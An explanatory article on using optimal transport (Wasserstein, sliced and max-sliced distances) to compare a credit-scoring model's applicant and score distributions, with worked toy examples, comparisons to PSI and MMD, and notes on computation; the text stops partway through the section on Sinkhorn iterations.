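# Comparing a model's input and output distributions with optimal transport, and certifying the result from finite samples

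## What it means to compare a model's input and output distributions

A predictive model takes in a population of cases and produces a population of predictions. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move mass from one arrangement to another, can be used to measure how far each population shifts between two years or two groups of people, or how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones. Because analysts only have samples, they also have to work out how much of a measured shift could be sampling error.

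Suppose a bank uses the same fixed credit model on last year's and this year's loan applicants, giving each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. The bank wants to know how much the distribution of applicants has changed between the two years and how much the distribution of scores has changed. Applicants may change a great deal in features that barely affect the score, which leaves the scores about the same. But even a slight change in one heavily weighted feature can raise many scores.

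Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, used real data of this kind. The training set had 1,119,699 loans that the US lender Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2016, and the test set had 56,311 loans from 2018, with 18 features per loan. Borrowers defaulted on 19.70% of the training loans, 23.12% of the 2017 loans and 15.75% of the 2018 loans. The default rate is neither an input nor an output of the model. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) treats a change in that rate as label drift and a change in the features as covariate drift. A bank can compare features and scores without waiting years to learn who repaid, but neither comparison alone shows whether the scores are still right.

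### Populations, samples and pushforwards

A predictor is a fixed function b that gives each input x an output b(x), here a single number, the risk score. The populations are the two unknown distributions that last year's and this year's applicants come from. The sample is the n applicants the bank has, and its empirical distribution puts mass 1/n on each.

If an applicant X is drawn from the population P, the distribution of the score b(X) is the pushforward of P by b, written b#P. The pushforward assigns to each range of scores the mass of the applicants whose scores fall in it. For a sample, as Nguyen (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, taking the pushforward moves each point and keeps its mass the same.

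As a toy example, suppose the bank records two features, debt-to-income ratio and credit utilisation, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and its predictor is their plain average. Four people apply each year.

| Last year's applicant | Score | This year's applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.9 |
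| (0.9, 0.7) | 0.8 | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.9 |

Two different applicants this year both score 0.9, so the pushforward has half its mass there. Nobody could recover the two applicants from the scores, so the bank has to look at both the input and output distributions.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in a 1781 memoir on digging out and filling in earth ("déblai et remblai"). He asked for a map that sends each particle of soil to one destination at the least total cost. Peyré (2025) points out in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that this formulation is limited because a map cannot split mass. If every score last year was 0.5, and this year half are 0.2 and half are 0.8, no map can turn last year's distribution into this year's.

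Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle in 1942 by replacing the map with a transport plan. For two samples, a plan is a table of non-negative numbers π(i, j), the amount of mass that travels from point i of the first sample to point j of the second. Each row must add up to the mass that point i starts with, and each column to the mass that point j ends with. For general distributions μ and ν, a plan is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X alone follows μ and Y alone follows ν; probabilists call it a coupling. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the best plan:

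$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\,\|X-Y\|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p\ge 1.$$

W_1 is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. W_2 is the square root of the least average squared distance, so it gives more weight to long moves. Both are in the same units as the quantity being compared, which makes them easier to interpret than most measures of difference. For example, a W_1 of 0.15 between two score distributions means that turning one into the other requires moving scores by at least 0.15 points on average across the whole population.

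W_1 is the smallest average absolute change in score over all transport plans. If the bank had scored the same people in both years, pairing each person's old score with their new one would be one such plan, so the average absolute change per person could exceed W_1 but never fall below it. For example, if two people with different scores swapped them and no one else's score changed, W_1 would be zero even though the average absolute change would be positive.

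Vaserstein formulated this distance as a metric on probability measures in 1969, and work by Rubner and colleagues in 2000 established the alternative name "earth mover's distance" in image processing, according to *Surrogate-Assisted Framework for SI-Compliant Interconnect Design Optimization Using the Earth Mover's Distance* (2026), a paper on circuit design.

### Why sorting is enough on a line

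Finding the best plan is in general a sizeable optimisation problem. For single numbers such as risk scores it reduces to sorting. The quantile function of a distribution gives, for each level u between 0 and 1, the value below which a share u of the distribution lies. More exactly, if F(x) is the share of mass at or below x, then F⁻¹(u) is the smallest x with F(x) ≥ u. In one dimension the best plan matches equal levels, the median with the median and the ninetieth percentile with the ninetieth percentile, and so

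$$W_p^p(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\big|^p\,du.$$

For two samples of the same size n, the integral is the average of the p-th powers of the gaps between paired values, where the smallest value in one sample is paired with the smallest in the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

The proof, given by both Nguyen and Peyré, is an exchange argument. Suppose a plan crosses two pairs, sending x to y′ and x′ to y, where x < x′ and y < y′. Swapping the destinations never raises the cost, because |x − y|^p is a convex function of x − y. For p = 2, the swap saves exactly 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y), which is positive. Crossings can therefore be removed one pair at a time, without raising the cost, until every pair is in order, and the only fully ordered plan is the sorted one.

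In the toy bank, the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are paired in order with 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so their average is W_1 = 0.6/4 = 0.15. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01, so W_2² = 0.12/4 = 0.03 and W_2 is about 0.173. The move from 0.6 to 0.9 accounts for half of W_1 but three quarters of W_2². Pairing 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.4 with 0.3 instead would raise the average squared gap from 0.03 to 0.05.

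With W_1, more than one transport plan can be optimal. Scores of 0.1 and 0.2 can become 0.2 and 0.3 if both rise by 0.1, or if the lower one rises to 0.3 and the other stays the same. The total distance is 0.2 either way. Peyré calls this book-shifting. With squared distances, the two short moves have the smaller total, 0.02 against 0.04.

The quantile formula also works when the bank has different numbers of applicants in the two years, as it usually will. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, use it to compare default scores between groups of borrowers. They merge the cumulative masses of the two sorted lists into one grid of levels, then add up the gaps between the scores, each weighted by the width of its step. Suppose last year's scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and this year's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The grid breaks at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The gaps on the four steps are 0.1, 0.3,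 0.1 and 0.3, and the widths are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so W_1 is 0.2. The plan takes half the mass at 0.5 from 0.2 and half from 0.6, so it splits the mass at both of last year's scores, which Monge's maps do not allow.

Comparing averages is simpler still, but it can miss changes that W_1 detects. In the four-point example, both methods give 0.15, because every matched score went up and the mean rose from 0.50 to 0.65. But if everyone scored 0.5 last year and this year half the applicants score 0.2 and half 0.8, the means are equal while W_1 is 0.3. A lender who approves everyone below 0.4 would go from approving no one to approving half the applicants.

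Banks usually make this comparison with the Population Stability Index (PSI), which Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, call an industry standard for credit-risk monitoring. An analyst sorts the values of a feature or score into bins, typically 10 to 20, and sums (p − q)(log p − log q) over them, where p and q are the shares of the two samples in each bin. The formula ignores which bins are neighbours. Suppose ten equal bins each held 10% of last year's scores, and 5% of all applicants have since left the lowest bin. The index is about 0.055 whether they moved up by 0.1 into the next bin or by 0.9 into the highest-risk bin, but W_1 is 0.005 in the first case and 0.045 in the second. The index is also undefined when a bin is empty, a problem the Wasserstein distance avoids because it needs no bins.

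### Slicing a population with many features

Applicants have many features, and points in a plane or a higher-dimensional space have no natural order to sort by. Julien Rabin, Gabriel Peyré, Julie Delon and Marc Bernot, working in computer graphics, got round this in 2011 by projecting both distributions onto a line, solving the easy problem there, and repeating over many lines. Tran (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals*, gives the definition in a compact form. A direction is a vector θ of length 1, and projecting x onto it yields the number θ·x. Write θ#μ for the distribution of θ·X when X follows μ, which is a pushforward like any other. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the one-dimensional costs over all directions:

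$$SW_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,W_p^p(\theta\#\mu,\ \theta\#\nu)\Big)^{1/p},$$

with θ uniform on the unit sphere.

Projecting the toy bank's applicants onto θ = (0.6, 0.8) sends the applicant (0.1, 0.3) to 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30. Last year's four applicants land at 0.30, 0.54, 0.88 and 1.10. This year's land at 0.40, 0.74, 1.28 and 1.24, or 0.40, 0.74, 1.24 and 1.28 once sorted. The gaps between the sorted values are 0.10, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.18. Along this line, W_1 is the mean gap, 0.21, and W_2² is the mean squared gap, 0.053.

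A single direction can entirely miss a difference between two distributions. Projecting onto (1, −1)/√2 keeps only the difference between the two features. Both years then land on the same four points and the distance is exactly zero, although no applicant this year has the same features as any applicant last year. The changes in the two features cancel along this line, but averaging over directions includes others that detect them. Projection never lengthens distances, so SW_p is at most W_p. For these eight applicants, the optimal plan in the original plane gives W_2² = 0.11, about twice the value along (0.6, 0.8).

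The toy predictor is a slice, because averaging the two features is the same as projecting onto (1, 1)/√2 and rescaling. Comparing its scores therefore compares the applicants along that one direction. Most credit models are nonlinear, but comparing their outputs still reveals only the differences that the model preserves in its scores.

### The comparisons in use

Work in this area sets inputs against inputs, outputs against outputs, or outputs against a target.

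- **Inputs with inputs.** The bank measures how far this year's applicants lie from last year's, usually by SW, which stays manageable when there are many features.
- **Outputs with outputs.** It pushes both populations through the same predictor and measures W between the two sets of scores. Medina-Olivares and colleagues make the same comparison between protected groups rather than between years.
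- **Outputs with a target.** Here one side is a score distribution that somebody has chosen, the target output distribution, and no population need yet exist that produces it.

Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, combine the first comparison with the last. They start from an observed, or factual, input population and look for an altered, or counterfactual, one whose SW² from the original and whose outputs' W² from the target both stay within chosen limits. Co-author Lei You (2025), in slides of the same title, gives an example that uses a neural network and the German Credit data set. The factual sample is 100 applicants with an average predicted risk of 31.3%, and the target is a Beta distribution representing very low-risk customers. The counterfactual applicants have an average predicted risk of 17.5%.

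The bank's two distances, one for inputs and one for outputs, are separate numbers, each in its own units. Nobody in this work measures the distance from the inputs to the outputs, because the cost ‖x − y‖ in the definition of W_p has no meaning when x and y lie in different spaces. A Lending Club applicant is a list of 18 entries, including income, debt ratio and length of employment, while a score is one number between 0 and 1. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance, a variant that Nguyen covers under cross-domain comparison, matches the pattern of distances inside one space with the pattern inside the other. It would measure whether applicants and scores have a similar shape, which is not the bank's question.

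### What certification from finite samples asks for

The figure of 0.15 describes only eight people, but the bank cares about the populations they came from. Tran notes that the population distributions are unknown and that only independent observations from them are available. Substituting the two samples for the two populations gives the plug-in estimate, which can be too high or too low. Even if nothing has changed between the years, the estimate will usually be above zero, because two samples from the same population hardly ever coincide.

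To certify that the two years' scores are close, the bank first fixes a tolerance, say a W_1 of 0.05 between them. Then, instead of relying on an estimate of the distance, it computes an upper confidence limit from the samples. This is a number that is at least the population distance with a stated probability, such as 95%. The bank certifies the result if this limit is below the tolerance. "From finite samples" means that the probability must hold for the number of applicants the bank actually has, not only as that number grows to infinity.

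## Choosing a distance for each side and reading the two together

A tolerance of 0.05 means little until the bank has chosen which distance it limits and what units the features are in. The outputs require few decisions because scores are single numbers, so the ordinary Wasserstein distance is enough. For the inputs, the bank has to choose between W and SW, put many different features on a common scale, and encode categories such as loan purpose as numbers. Any of these choices can change the result several-fold.

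Cao and colleagues chose slicing for the inputs because its sampling error does not grow with the number of features, and because it allows confidence intervals and can be interpreted in terms of quantiles. Their tolerances limit squared distances, so an output tolerance of 0.01 allows a W_2 of up to 0.1.

### Why not Kullback–Leibler or maximum mean discrepancy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities. The Population Stability Index is a binned version of it, summed in both directions. The divergence has the advantage of not depending on units, so converting income from dollars to euros leaves it unchanged. But it needs densities, which the bank would have to estimate, and it is infinite if some of this year's applicants lie where last year's population had no mass. Like the index, it ignores how far apart the values are.

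Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only samples. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two points are, and compares the average similarity within each population with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from one population and Y and Y′ from the other. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), whose bandwidth σ sets the distance at which two points stop counting as similar. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances*, point out that MMD extends to text and graphs, has an unbiased estimate, and lends itself to significance tests. They also warn that it approaches zero when the bandwidth is very small or very large.

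Suppose everyone scored 0.2 last year and everyone scores 0.5 this year. With a bandwidth of 0.1, MMD is 1.406. If everyone had moved to 0.8 instead, twice as far, MMD would be 1.414. With a bandwidth of 1, the two values are 0.30 and 0.57. W_1 is 0.3 and 0.6, and it has no parameter to tune. *Magnitude Distance* (2026) also reports that MMD was unstable across kernel choices in repeated draws of 500 points from each of two Gaussian distributions whose means were 2 apart.

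MMD can still be as good a detector. Bischoff and colleagues compared a ten-dimensional standard normal distribution with a copy whose first coordinate they had shifted by one. SW, MMD and a trained classifier all separated the two reliably, and none was clearly best. The Wasserstein family suits this case because the bank wants a tolerance in score points or standard deviations, and an MMD of 0.3 can't be read in those units. *TRIG* (2026), a study of image generators, adds that SW makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions and takes less computation than MMD on large samples.

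### Order 1 or order 2

W_1 is never larger than W_2, and the two are equal when the best plan moves all the mass the same distance. W_2 is much larger when the best plan moves a small share of the mass a long way. If everyone scored 0 last year and 1% of applicants score 1 this year, with the rest still at 0, W_1 is 0.01 and W_2 is 0.1. If every score rises by 0.01, both are 0.01. A bank that worries about a small group's scores changing much more than the rest would do better with W_2, though the same property makes W_2 more sensitive to a few faulty records.

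W_1 never exceeds W_2. For scores between 0 and 1, a squared gap never exceeds the gap itself, so W_2 is at most √W_1. If W_1 is 0.01, for example, W_2 can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1. Order 1 is easier to explain to a manager and connects directly to averages of Lipschitz functions. Order 2 has simpler geometry because squared distances along perpendicular directions add.

### Putting the features on one scale

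All the distances in the Wasserstein family depend on the units of the features. Suppose the bank records each applicant's debt-to-income ratio and annual income, and that change A raises every ratio by 0.10 while change B raises every income by $2,000. Within each change, all applicants move the same distance in the same direction, so W_2 equals that distance.

| Units | W_2 for change A | W_2 for change B |
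|---|---|---|
| Ratio as recorded, income in thousands of dollars | 0.10 | 2 |
| Ratio as recorded, income in millions of dollars | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Standard deviations (0.2 for the ratio, $40,000 for income) | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With income in thousands, B looks 20 times as large as A. With income in millions, A looks 50 times as large as B.

Rescaling can also change which applicants the best plan pairs. Suppose two people applied last year, with features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two this year, with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both years, but the two features rose together last year and move in opposite directions this year. Both possible pairings move each applicant a distance of 1, so W_2 is 1. If the bank divides the first feature by ten, the best plan changes only that feature and W_2 falls to 0.1. If it multiplies the first feature by ten instead,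 the best plan changes only the second and W_2 stays at 1.

The common remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The choice of sample used to compute these statistics matters. *TRIG* computes both from the reference set alone. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), where one of 12 coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than others, computes them from all the samples pooled, so that every pair shares one scale.

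Pooling understates shifts in the mean, which is a drawback for a bank that monitors drift. If two samples of equal size each have standard deviation 1 and their means are δ apart, the pooled variance is 1 + δ²/4, so a larger shift is divided by a larger standard deviation. A shift of 2 becomes 1.41, and no shift in a single feature can come out above 2. Standardising each year by its own statistics would be worse, because it would erase any change in the mean or spread. Fixing the scale once, from last year's applicants, avoids both problems and keeps next year's figure comparable with this year's. The bank still has to check for features that hardly varied last year, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes trivial changes look large.

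### Categories

One-hot coding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. The straight-line distance between any two different categories is then √2, so "employed one year" is as far from "employed two years" as it is from "employed ten years". *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) gives the distance under a norm of order q as the q-th root of 2.

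If 10% of applicants have to change category, the one-hot columns alone give a W_1 of 0.14 and a W_2 of 0.45. According to *Transformers for Tabular Data* (2025), there is no good way to say whether this is more or less than a shift of 0.45 standard deviations in everyone's income, because distances between dummy variables are not directly comparable with distances between continuous features. Standardising the one-hot columns makes the problem worse for rare categories, since the distance between a category that holds half of all applicants and one that holds 1% rises from 1.41 to about 10.2.

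One option is to drop such features. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) removes the sex category from a data set on abalone before standardising the remaining features. A bank that did this would need to compare category shares separately. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) instead fits a multinomial regression that predicts the category, and replaces each label with the predicted probabilities. A tenant whose finances resemble a homeowner's then lies close to the homeowners. The drawback is that the distance now depends on a second fitted model. A bank that keeps one-hot columns should at least choose their weight deliberately, for example by deciding how many standard deviations of income a change of category is worth.

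### Why slicing shrinks the distance

Suppose every applicant moves by the same vector v. The plan that sends each x to x + v has an average squared displacement of |v|². No plan has a smaller one, because the average displacement is v under any plan, and an average squared length is at least the squared length of the average. Hence W_2 = |v|.

Now project onto a direction θ. The projected population shifts by θ·v, so its squared W_2 is (θ·v)². The squared coordinates of θ add up to 1, and by symmetry each of the d coordinates has the same average square, 1/d. Averaging over all directions therefore gives

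$$SW_2^2=\mathbb{E}_\theta(\theta\cdot v)^2=\frac{|v|^2}{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad SW_2=\frac{|v|}{\sqrt d}.$$

In 25 dimensions, a shift of length 1 has W_2 = 1, SW_2 = 0.2 and SW_2² = 0.04. SW_1 is also smaller than W_1 for a shift, but by a different factor. In *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures*, Noroozi (2026) derives the exact ratio of SW_1 to W_1 for shifts, which is 1/2 in three dimensions and works out to about 0.16 in 25.

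A tolerance set for W therefore cannot be used for SW. Suppose a bank with 25 standardised features accepts W_2² up to 0.05, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations in one feature. If it applies the same limit to SW_2², it will accept a shift of 1.1 standard deviations. SW is a fifth of W in this case, although Cao and colleagues describe it as an approximation of W.

Adding columns can lower SW_2 even when they hold no information. *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* (Tran, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the data vary in only k of d dimensions, SW_2² is k/d times its value in those k dimensions alone. Adding seven constant columns to 18 features therefore cuts SW_2² by 28% but leaves W_2 unchanged.

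Multiplying SW_2 by √d removes both effects, since √d·SW_2 equals |v| for a shift and constant columns do not affect it. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2026) prove in *Partial Identification under High-Dimensional Potential Outcomes and Confounders via Optimal Transport* that √d·SW_2 also never exceeds W_2. They project the optimal transport plan for W_2 onto each direction. The projected plan may not be optimal in that direction, so its mean squared displacement is at least the squared one-dimensional distance. That displacement averages W_2²/d over all directions, so SW_2² ≤ W_2²/d.

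But √d·SW_2 can be much smaller than W_2 when the change is not a shift. In the two-applicant example, projecting onto a direction with coordinates (c, s) gives a W_2 equal to the smaller of |c| and |s|. Averaging its square over all directions gives SW_2² = 0.182, so √2·SW_2 is 0.60, while W_2 is 1.

Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, review and complete the answer to how far SW_1 can fall below W_1. For populations inside a ball of fixed size in d dimensions, the best general upper bound on W_1 is a constant times SW_1 to the power 1/d. In 25 dimensions, halving that bound would require SW_1 to shrink by a factor of 2²⁵, about 34 million. The bad cases perturb a flat population slightly along the one axis perpendicular to it, and few random directions are close enough to that axis to reveal the change.

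Real applicants may never look like that, and SW is still zero only when the two populations coincide. But although SW_2 is at most t/√d whenever W_2 is at most t, a bank that certifies an SW_2 below t/√d has not shown that W_2 is below t.

### Better directions, and slices that bend

The max-sliced distance replaces the average over directions with the largest value:

$$\text{max-}SW_p(P,Q)=\max_{|\theta|=1}W_p(\theta\#P,\theta\#Q).$$

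The max-sliced distance lies between SW_p and W_p. For a shift by v, the best direction is v, so the distance equals |v| and the factor √d disappears. In the two-applicant example, the diagonal direction gives 0.71, which is better than 0.60 but still short of 1. Computing the distance requires a search over directions, and a search that stops at a poor direction gives too small a value.

Niles-Weed and Shkrob proved that the best general upper bound on W_1 is a constant times the max-sliced distance to the power 2/(d + 2). In 25 dimensions, halving this bound requires the max-sliced distance to shrink by a factor of about 11,600. To prove that no better general bound is possible, they combined small perturbations along many well-separated directions, so that any one direction accounts for only a small part of the total. They also found a much better bound for the case where one population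 consists of separate points and the optimal plan sends all mass to the nearest of them. W_p is then at most a constant times √d·K·SW_p, where K depends on how the points are spread and never exceeds their number. With thousands of applicants as the points, K may be too large for this bound to help a bank.

Wang and colleagues combine a search with an average. They pick a subspace V of r dimensions where most of the change seems to lie, compute the ordinary W_2 there, and use slicing on the remaining k = d − r dimensions:

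$$W_2^2(P,Q)\ \ge\ W_2^2(P^V,Q^V)+k\,SW_2^2(P^{\perp},Q^{\perp}).$$

Here P^V is the projection of P onto V, and P^⊥ is its projection onto the orthogonal complement of V. The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of each move splits into a part inside V and a part outside it, and neither part can average less than its own transport cost. The factor k compensates for the reduction that slicing causes in the residual term. In the two-applicant example, taking the diagonal as V gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is exactly W_2². Taking the first feature as V gives 0 + 0, so the bound can be exact or vacuous depending on the subspace. It is tight when the change splits into independent parts inside and outside V and the outside part is equally strong in all directions.

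In a synthetic test with 30 dimensions, Wang and colleagues put 90% of the squared movement into five dimensions. The combined bound came closer to the true W_2² than the five-dimensional term alone, while d·SW_2² stayed below the true value. On a 27-dimensional set of hospital outcomes, where the true distance was unknown, the combined bound was again higher than the projection alone, and both were well above d·SW_2². These are all lower bounds, so the highest is the best. A lower bound can show that two populations are far apart but can't certify that they are close.

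Straight directions are not the only possible slices. Call a function f 1-Lipschitz if f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than |x − y|. By a classical theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, W_1 is the largest difference between the average of f over one population and its average over the other, taken over all such functions. A function that attains the maximum is a transport potential. Díaz Martín, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich Slice*, use each f as a possibly curved slice and prove

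$$L(f)\ \le\ W_1(P,Q)\ \le\ U(f).$$

L(f) is the one-dimensional distance W_1(f#P, f#Q). U(f) is the lowest cost, measured in the original space, among the plans that are optimal after slicing. L(f) ≤ W_1(P, Q) because f never stretches distances, and W_1(P, Q) ≤ U(f) because U(f) is the cost of a transport plan between P and Q. If f is a transport potential, L(f) and U(f) both equal W_1(P, Q).

For the two-applicant example, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearer of last year's two applicants. It is 0 for both of last year's applicants and 1 for both of this year's, so L(f) is 1, whereas the best straight slice reached only 0.71. We still have to choose the lowest-cost plan in U(f), because slicing can leave many plans tied. Díaz Martín and colleagues place one population on a circle of radius 2 and the other on a circle of radius 1, and slice by distance from the centre. Every pairing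 then looks optimal, but its actual cost ranges from 1, for points on the same side, to 3, for points on opposite sides. Finding a transport potential is as hard as the original problem, so the result doesn't make the computation easier, but it shows what straight slices lack.

### How far the outputs can move

A predictor b is L-Lipschitz if |b(x) − b(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all inputs x and y. For such a predictor, the movement of the inputs limits the movement of the outputs:

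$$W_p(b\#P,\,b\#Q)\ \le\ L\cdot W_p(P,Q).$$

To prove it, take the best plan (X, Y) between P and Q. Then (b(X), b(Y)) is a plan between the two output distributions, though perhaps not the best one. So

$$W_p^p(b\#P,b\#Q)\le\mathbb{E}|b(X)-b(Y)|^p\le L^p\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|^p=L^p\,W_p^p(P,Q).$$

The toy bank's predictor averages two features, so L = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The eight applicants had an input W_2 of 0.33, so the output W_2 could be at most 0.23, and it was 0.17.

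Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove a converse on single points. If, for every ρ, moving any one input by at most ρ moves its output by at most Lρ, then b is L-Lipschitz. They identify this with individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. So no constant smaller than b's best Lipschitz constant can work for all pairs of populations.

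L depends on the units of the features, so the bank has to compute it on the same scale as W. For a logistic regression with weight vector w, L is |w|/4. A decision tree has no finite L, because its output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

The inequality also fails if SW replaces W on the input side. If a linear predictor b(x) = w·x has |w| = L and every input shifts by a vector v in the same direction as w, the outputs move by L·|v|. SW_2 between the original and shifted inputs is only |v|/√d, so the output distance is √d times L·SW_2. With d = 25 features, L = 1 and a unit shift, the outputs move by 1, while L·SW_2 is 0.2. If v makes an angle φ with w, the factor is √d·|cos φ|, so for shifts it is never more than √d.

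Other changes can exceed that. In the two-applicant example, the toy bank's predictor gives scores of 0 and 1 last year and 0.5 twice this year, so the output W_2 is 0.5, while L·SW_2 is 0.30. The ratio is 1.66, which is larger than √2 (about 1.41). Using the max-sliced distance restores the inequality for linear predictors, because w is among the directions over which the maximum is taken. The inequality can still fail for nonlinear predictors. The function f above is 1-Lipschitz, but its outputs move by 1 when the max-sliced input distance is 0.71.

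A small certified SW on a bank's inputs therefore doesn't bound the change in its scores. The bank also has to measure the outputs, which is easy because it owns the predictor.

### Reading the two distances together

Suppose the bank has 25 standardised features and a linear model that uses only the first, with weight 1. Shifts of different sizes produce all four combinations of small and large movement in the input and output distributions.

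| Change to every applicant | Input W_2 | Input SW_2 | Output W_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature rises by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Second feature rises by 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| First feature rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First feature rises by 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

Whether a value counts as small depends on the sample and the distance used. Bischoff and colleagues find absolute values hard to interpret, and compare each distance with the one between two samples from the same population. A bank can do the same by splitting last year's applicants at random into two groups.

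If the input and output distances are both small, the bank has found no sign of a change in who applies or how they score. The distances don't measure whether the scores are still accurate.

**When the input distance is large but the output distance is small**, the applicants have changed in ways that the model ignores, or in ways that cancel out, such as higher debt with lower credit utilisation in the toy bank. This may be harmless, or the model may be missing something that now matters, so somebody should check which features moved.

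**Small input distance, large output distance.** Either a modest change has affected a heavily weighted feature, or many applicants were close to a threshold. Before attributing the result to the model, the bank should check whether the sliced distance understates the input change, by computing √d·SW_2 or the distance along the model's weights. If it has the full W and knows L, it can also check whether the output distance exceeds L·W by more than sampling error, which would suggest that L is wrong or that the two years' data were prepared differently.

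If the input and output distances are both large, the applicant population has changed and the scores have changed with it. That may be what a good model should do if this year's applicants really are riskier.

### What neither distance detects

Both distances compare populations, not individuals, so the output distance is zero if people only swap scores. Wang and colleagues face the same limit when comparing patients' outcomes with and without a treatment. W_2² is only the smallest possible average squared change per person, and the true average could be anywhere between that and the largest value that any pairing of the outcomes gives.

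With a fixed predictor, two people can swap scores only if their features change, but if the bank replaces its model, they can swap scores with the same features. For example, this year's two applicants have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model that uses only the first feature scores them 1 and 0, and one that uses only the second scores them 0 and 1. The input and score distributions are the same under both models, but each person's score has changed. To detect this, the bank has to match records by person and compare the scores directly.

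Neither distance uses the true labels. Suppose that in each of two years, 1,000 applicants with the same features have a score of 0.2, and that 200 of them default in the first year but 400 in the second. Both distances are zero, even though the score equals the default rate in the first year and is only half of it in the second. A recession or a rise in interest rates can change the relation between features and repayment in this way, and only repayment data will reveal it. Any bound on a model's loss that is based on these distances has to assume that the relation stays the same, or limit its change separately.

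## Computing the distances and what it costs

For single numbers, sorting gives the exact W quickly. With 25 features per applicant, exact W requires solving for a whole transport plan, and the computation grows steeply with the number of applicants. SW replaces that problem with many small sorts, but adds a random error that depends on how many directions the bank uses. None of these methods reduces sampling error, because even an exact computation gives only the distance between two samples.

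### Solving for the best plan

Suppose the bank has n applicants from each year. It fills an n × n table with the cost of every possible move, C(i, j) = |x_i − y_j|^p. It then looks for the plan π with the lowest total cost Σ π(i, j)·C(i, j), subject to every row and column of π adding up to 1/n. The total cost and the constraints are linear in π, so this is a linear program with n² unknowns.

The usual solver, the network simplex method, starts with any valid plan that uses at most 2n − 1 routes. It assigns a number f_i to each old applicant and g_j to each new applicant so that f_i + g_j = C(i, j) on every route in the plan. If an unused route has C(i, j) < f_i + g_j, moving mass onto it lowers the total cost, so the solver does that, updates the numbers and repeats. It stops when no such route is left. At that point C(i, j) ≥ f_i + g_j for every pair, so any plan costs at least (Σf_i +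 Σg_j)/n. The current plan costs exactly this much, so it is optimal.

Tran gives a worst case of order n³ log n for standard exact algorithms. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 10¹⁰ steps for 1,000 applicants and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ for 100,000. *Highly Data Parallelizable Estimation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Vauthier, Mérigot and Korba, 2026) cites dedicated algorithms for two samples of equal size that take on the order of n^2.5 log n steps. Solvers often need far fewer steps than the worst case, but memory can run out before running time becomes a problem. At 8 bytes per entry, the cost table takes 8 MB for 1,000 applicants and 80 GB for 100,000.

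### Entropic regularisation and its bias

A cheaper approach is to accept a slightly blurred plan. Entropic regularisation subtracts ε times the entropy of the plan from its cost, where the entropy is −Σ π log π. This favours plans that spread mass over many routes. The solution has the form π(i, j) = u_i·K(i, j)·v_j with K(i, j) = exp(−C(i, j)/ε), so only the 2n numbers u and v are unknown. Richard Sinkhorn studied the iteration that finds them in the 1960s, and Marco Cuturi brought it to machine learning in 2013:

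1. Set every v_j to 1.
2. Set u_i = (1/n) / Σ_j K(i, j)·v_j, which makes the rows add up correctly.
3. Set v_j = (1/n) / Σ_i K(i, j)·u_i, which makes the columns add up but disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both are correct to within a small error.

Each round takes about 2n² multiplications. Five hundred rounds would need 10⁹ for 1,000 applicants and 10¹³ for 100,000.

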